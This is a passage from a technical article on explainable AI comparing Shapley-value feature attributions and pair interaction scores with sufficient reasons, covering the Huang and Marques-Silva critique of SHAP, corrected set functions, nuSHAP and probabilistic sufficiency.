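| AND | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1/2 |
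| Parity | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 |

Majority has three sufficient reasons, each a pair of features, yet all its pair scores are zero. Parity has the same Shapley values and pair scores as majority, but its only sufficient reason contains all three features, since changing any one of them reverses the output. AND has the same reasons as parity but different pair scores. So neither kind of explanation can be derived from the other.

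If adding a feature never turns the output from 1 to 0, the sufficient reasons determine v, because v(S) is 1 exactly when S contains one of them. This covers AND, OR and every vote with positive weights. In the earlier votes among eleven features, the Shapley interaction index (SII) was zero for every threshold from 2 to 10, but each sufficient reason contains as many features as the threshold. The list of sufficient reasons can be long, though. A vote that needs six of eleven features has 462, and a user who sees only one might think that the other five features don't matter.

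For other rules, the reasons lose information. On three features, 64 true/false rules return 0 at the baseline and 1 at (1, 1, 1), but they share only 18 lists of sufficient reasons. Eight rules, including AND and parity, have {1, 2, 3} as their only reason. Order-2 Faith-Shap scores distinguish all 64 rules except majority and parity, which get the same scores. With so few features, the scores identify the rule more often, but the reasons are easier to use because each one is a true statement about the model.

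Sufficient reasons also help interpret the ambiguous negative scores in *How do features act in an individual prediction*, where an OR with both inputs high and an AND with only the first input high both had a pair score of −0.25. The OR has two sufficient reasons, {1} and {2}, but the AND has only {2}, because its low second input is enough to make the output 0. Feature 1 is in no sufficient reason for the AND's output, so it cannot substitute for feature 2.

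### Irrelevant features with nonzero scores

In this literature, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that Shapley values can contradict relevance in both directions. Their example is the rule

(x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x3)

which returns x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. They remove features by averaging over both possible values with equal weight.

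At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the only sufficient reason is {1, 2}. Feature 3 is irrelevant because x1 = 1 makes the model use x2 instead. To calculate its Shapley value, consider what it adds to each set of other features:

| Features already kept | Average output without feature 3 | With feature 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Feature 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Feature 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
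| Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted differences sum to 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. Feature 3 gets this score because it affects the average output whenever feature 1 is missing.

The opposite failure occurs at (1, 1, 1), where the sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Feature 1 is relevant, but its Shapley value is zero because it contributes 1/4 when only feature 2 is present and −1/4 when only feature 3 is present, and these cancel. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a more striking case, a four-feature decision tree whose only sufficient reason is {1, 2}. Features 1 and 2 both score zero, while the irrelevant features 3 and 4 score −0.042 and −0.208.

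*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of failure. Marques-Silva's conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) counts these failures over all 65,536 true/false functions of four features.

| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 65,320 | 99.7% |
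| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 7,800 | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score and a relevant one has zero | 2,592 | 4.0% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1,248 | 1.9% |

The comparisons ignore the signs of the scores. A function counts toward these shares if it fails at even one of its 16 inputs. Failures are rarer when counted by input. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most 10% of cases and has the largest score in 0.16%. Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained model, so the counts don't predict how often SHAP misleads people in practice. Failures can also occur outside true/false models. Létoffé and colleagues construct a continuous model with real-valued features in which the only relevant feature scores zero.

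In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva write that they cannot see what Shapley values could mean without misleading people. They are responding to the objection that Shapley values and sufficient reasons measure different things. They also cite an influential earlier justification of Shapley values, according to which any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero.

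This answer is only partly convincing. Shapley's axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes v, and feature 3 does change v when feature 1 is missing. So the example contradicts a common description of Shapley values but not the axiom. The scores also have a clear meaning as average changes in the expected output. But they are a poor guide to which feature values must stay fixed to keep a prediction, and labelling a ranking "importance" encourages readers to use it that way.

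### A different set function

Shapley's axioms apply to any set function, so Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the failures to the choice of v rather than to the Shapley value. They argue that existing alternatives, including baselines, have the same problem. The example supports their argument about baselines. At (1, 0, 1) with a baseline of zeros, feature 3 scores 1/2 although it is irrelevant, and feature 2 is relevant but scores zero because its value is the same in the input and the baseline.

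One proposed alternative sets v(S) to the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in S keep their values. This avoids arbitrary effects from the numbers assigned to classes. Suppose a model returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns 1 − 6α if x2 = 0 and 1 + 2α if x2 = 1, where α is any nonzero number. At (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output, yet the usual Shapley values are 0 for feature 1 and α for feature 2. With the alternative v(S), the scores don't depend on α, and feature 1 gets the larger one.

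For a true/false model, using the probability of the same prediction instead of the average output changes at most the sign of the scores. If the prediction is 1, this probability is the average output, so the scores stay the same. If the prediction is 0, it is 1 minus the average output, so the scores only change sign. The failures in the table therefore remain.

The full repair replaces the probability with a yes-or-no test:

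v(S) = 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The Shapley values of this function are zero for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones. At (1, 0, 1), the example's scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. At (1, 1, 1), they become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, with feature 2 highest because it belongs to both sufficient reasons. The corrected scores always sum to 1, so they no longer account for the difference between the output and its average. They also cannot be negative.

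### The criticism and the repair for pairs

The papers on corrected scores deal with single features, and no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to extend either the criticism or the correction to pair scores. But the SII is simple to calculate for the same example, and the table gives it for both set functions.

| Input | Set function | Pair 1 and 2 | Pair 1 and 3 | Pair 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
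| (1, 0, 1) | Average output | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | Guarantee | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Average output | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Guarantee | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

When pair scores are computed from the average output, the criticism applies to them as well. At (1, 0, 1), features 1 and 3 have the same pair score as features 1 and 2, although features 1 and 2 form the only sufficient reason and feature 3 is irrelevant. At (1, 1, 1), features 2 and 3 form a sufficient reason but have a pair score of zero. Pair scores do correct one of the earlier failures: feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero, but its pair scores of 1/4 and −1/4 show that the model uses it.

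The guarantee function gives clearer pair scores here. At (1, 1, 1), feature 2 guarantees the output only together with feature 1 or feature 3, so its pair scores are positive. Features 1 and 3 can replace each other, so their pair score is negative. Any irrelevant feature would score zero in every pair because it never changes whether a set is sufficient.

The repair would not solve every problem with pair scores. For the majority vote at (1, 1, 1), the guarantee function is the vote itself, so every pair still scores zero even though it is a sufficient reason. That zero comes from averaging over contexts, not from the choice of v. For parity, the guarantee function is an AND, which raises each pair score from 0 to 1/2. The corrected scores would therefore distinguish parity from majority but not from AND.

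The closest related work, *InstaSHAP*, attributes the criticism by Huang and Marques-Silva, along with others, to interactions between features. Its limit on Faith-Shap implies that pair scores have similar trouble with interactions among more than two features. Scores can also fail to match relevance when there are no interactions. Suppose a model returns x1, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. At x1 = 1, the output equals its average, so feature 1 scores zero, although only its value guarantees the output.

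### Which models solvers can handle

Marques-Silva's talk sorts models by how hard it is to compute one reason, taking into account advances up to 2024.

| Model | Finding one reason |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, naive Bayes, monotonic classifiers | Fast even in the worst case |
| Random forests, boosted trees, decision lists | Hard in the worst case, efficient in practice |
| Neural networks | Hard, with some practical progress since 2023 |
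| Bayesian networks | Hard in theory and in practice |

Progress on neural networks includes reasons that guarantee the prediction only within a certain distance of the input. Language models do not appear in the classification. Pair scores apply much more widely, since SPEX can handle texts of about 1,000 words.

Corrected scores are harder to compute than a single reason. If a score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant, computing it also determines whether the feature is relevant, which is NP-hard even for some simple classifiers. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) concludes that no such score can be computed efficiently in general. Huang and Marques-Silva made the same argument in 2023 about a class of logical circuits for which ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute.

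The nuSHAP tool by Marques-Silva and colleagues gets around this by checking sufficiency only on a sample, such as the training data, and estimating the scores from random orders of the features. This guarantee is weaker, as an example from the talk shows. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1), with a prediction of 1. The sample also contains (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), with the same prediction, and four cases with a prediction of 0: (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The contrastive reasons are the smallest sets of features on which the input differs from one of those four, {1, 2} and {1, 4}. The sufficient reasons are then {1} and {2, 4}. Two other cases support the first, but the second holds only because no other case in the sample has a 1 for both features 2 and 4.

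Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and gives more weight to the top few features. Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree on the small iris dataset, 0.37 for a logistic regression on income data and 0.00 for a neural network on handwritten digits. The comparison measures only how much the tools disagree, though Létoffé and colleagues see the results as further evidence against SHAP. The digits are also a hard case for nuSHAP, since a few pixel values may single out one image among the roughly 2,900 in the sample. nuSHAP took 49 seconds per image on the digits and SHAP took 281, but SHAP was faster on several small datasets.

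### Sufficiency with high probability

Sufficient reasons can be too long to be useful, because ruling out a rare exception may require fixing many features. Shorter reasons are possible if the prediction only has to stay the same with a probability of, say, 90%. In the six-of-eleven vote, if each free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixing four features at 1 keeps the result with a probability of about 94%, so a reason needs only four features instead of six.

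The result now depends on the threshold and on the distribution of the inputs. At a threshold of 75%, any single feature is a sufficient reason for a majority vote of three, so the vote has the same sufficient reasons as an OR does under the exact definition. At this threshold, an OR of three features needs no features, because it returns 1 for seven of the eight possible inputs. AND and parity still need all three.

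Adding a feature can also make a set less sufficient, which is impossible with exact guarantees. The rule that returns x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 otherwise is an example. Fixing only x3 = 1 gives the output 1 with probability 75%. Fixing x1 = 1 as well lowers this to 50%, because the output is then x2, which is still free. At a threshold of 70%, {3} passes and {1, 3} fails. A procedure that tries to remove feature 2 from the full set would therefore keep it as indispensable, even though {3} passes without it.
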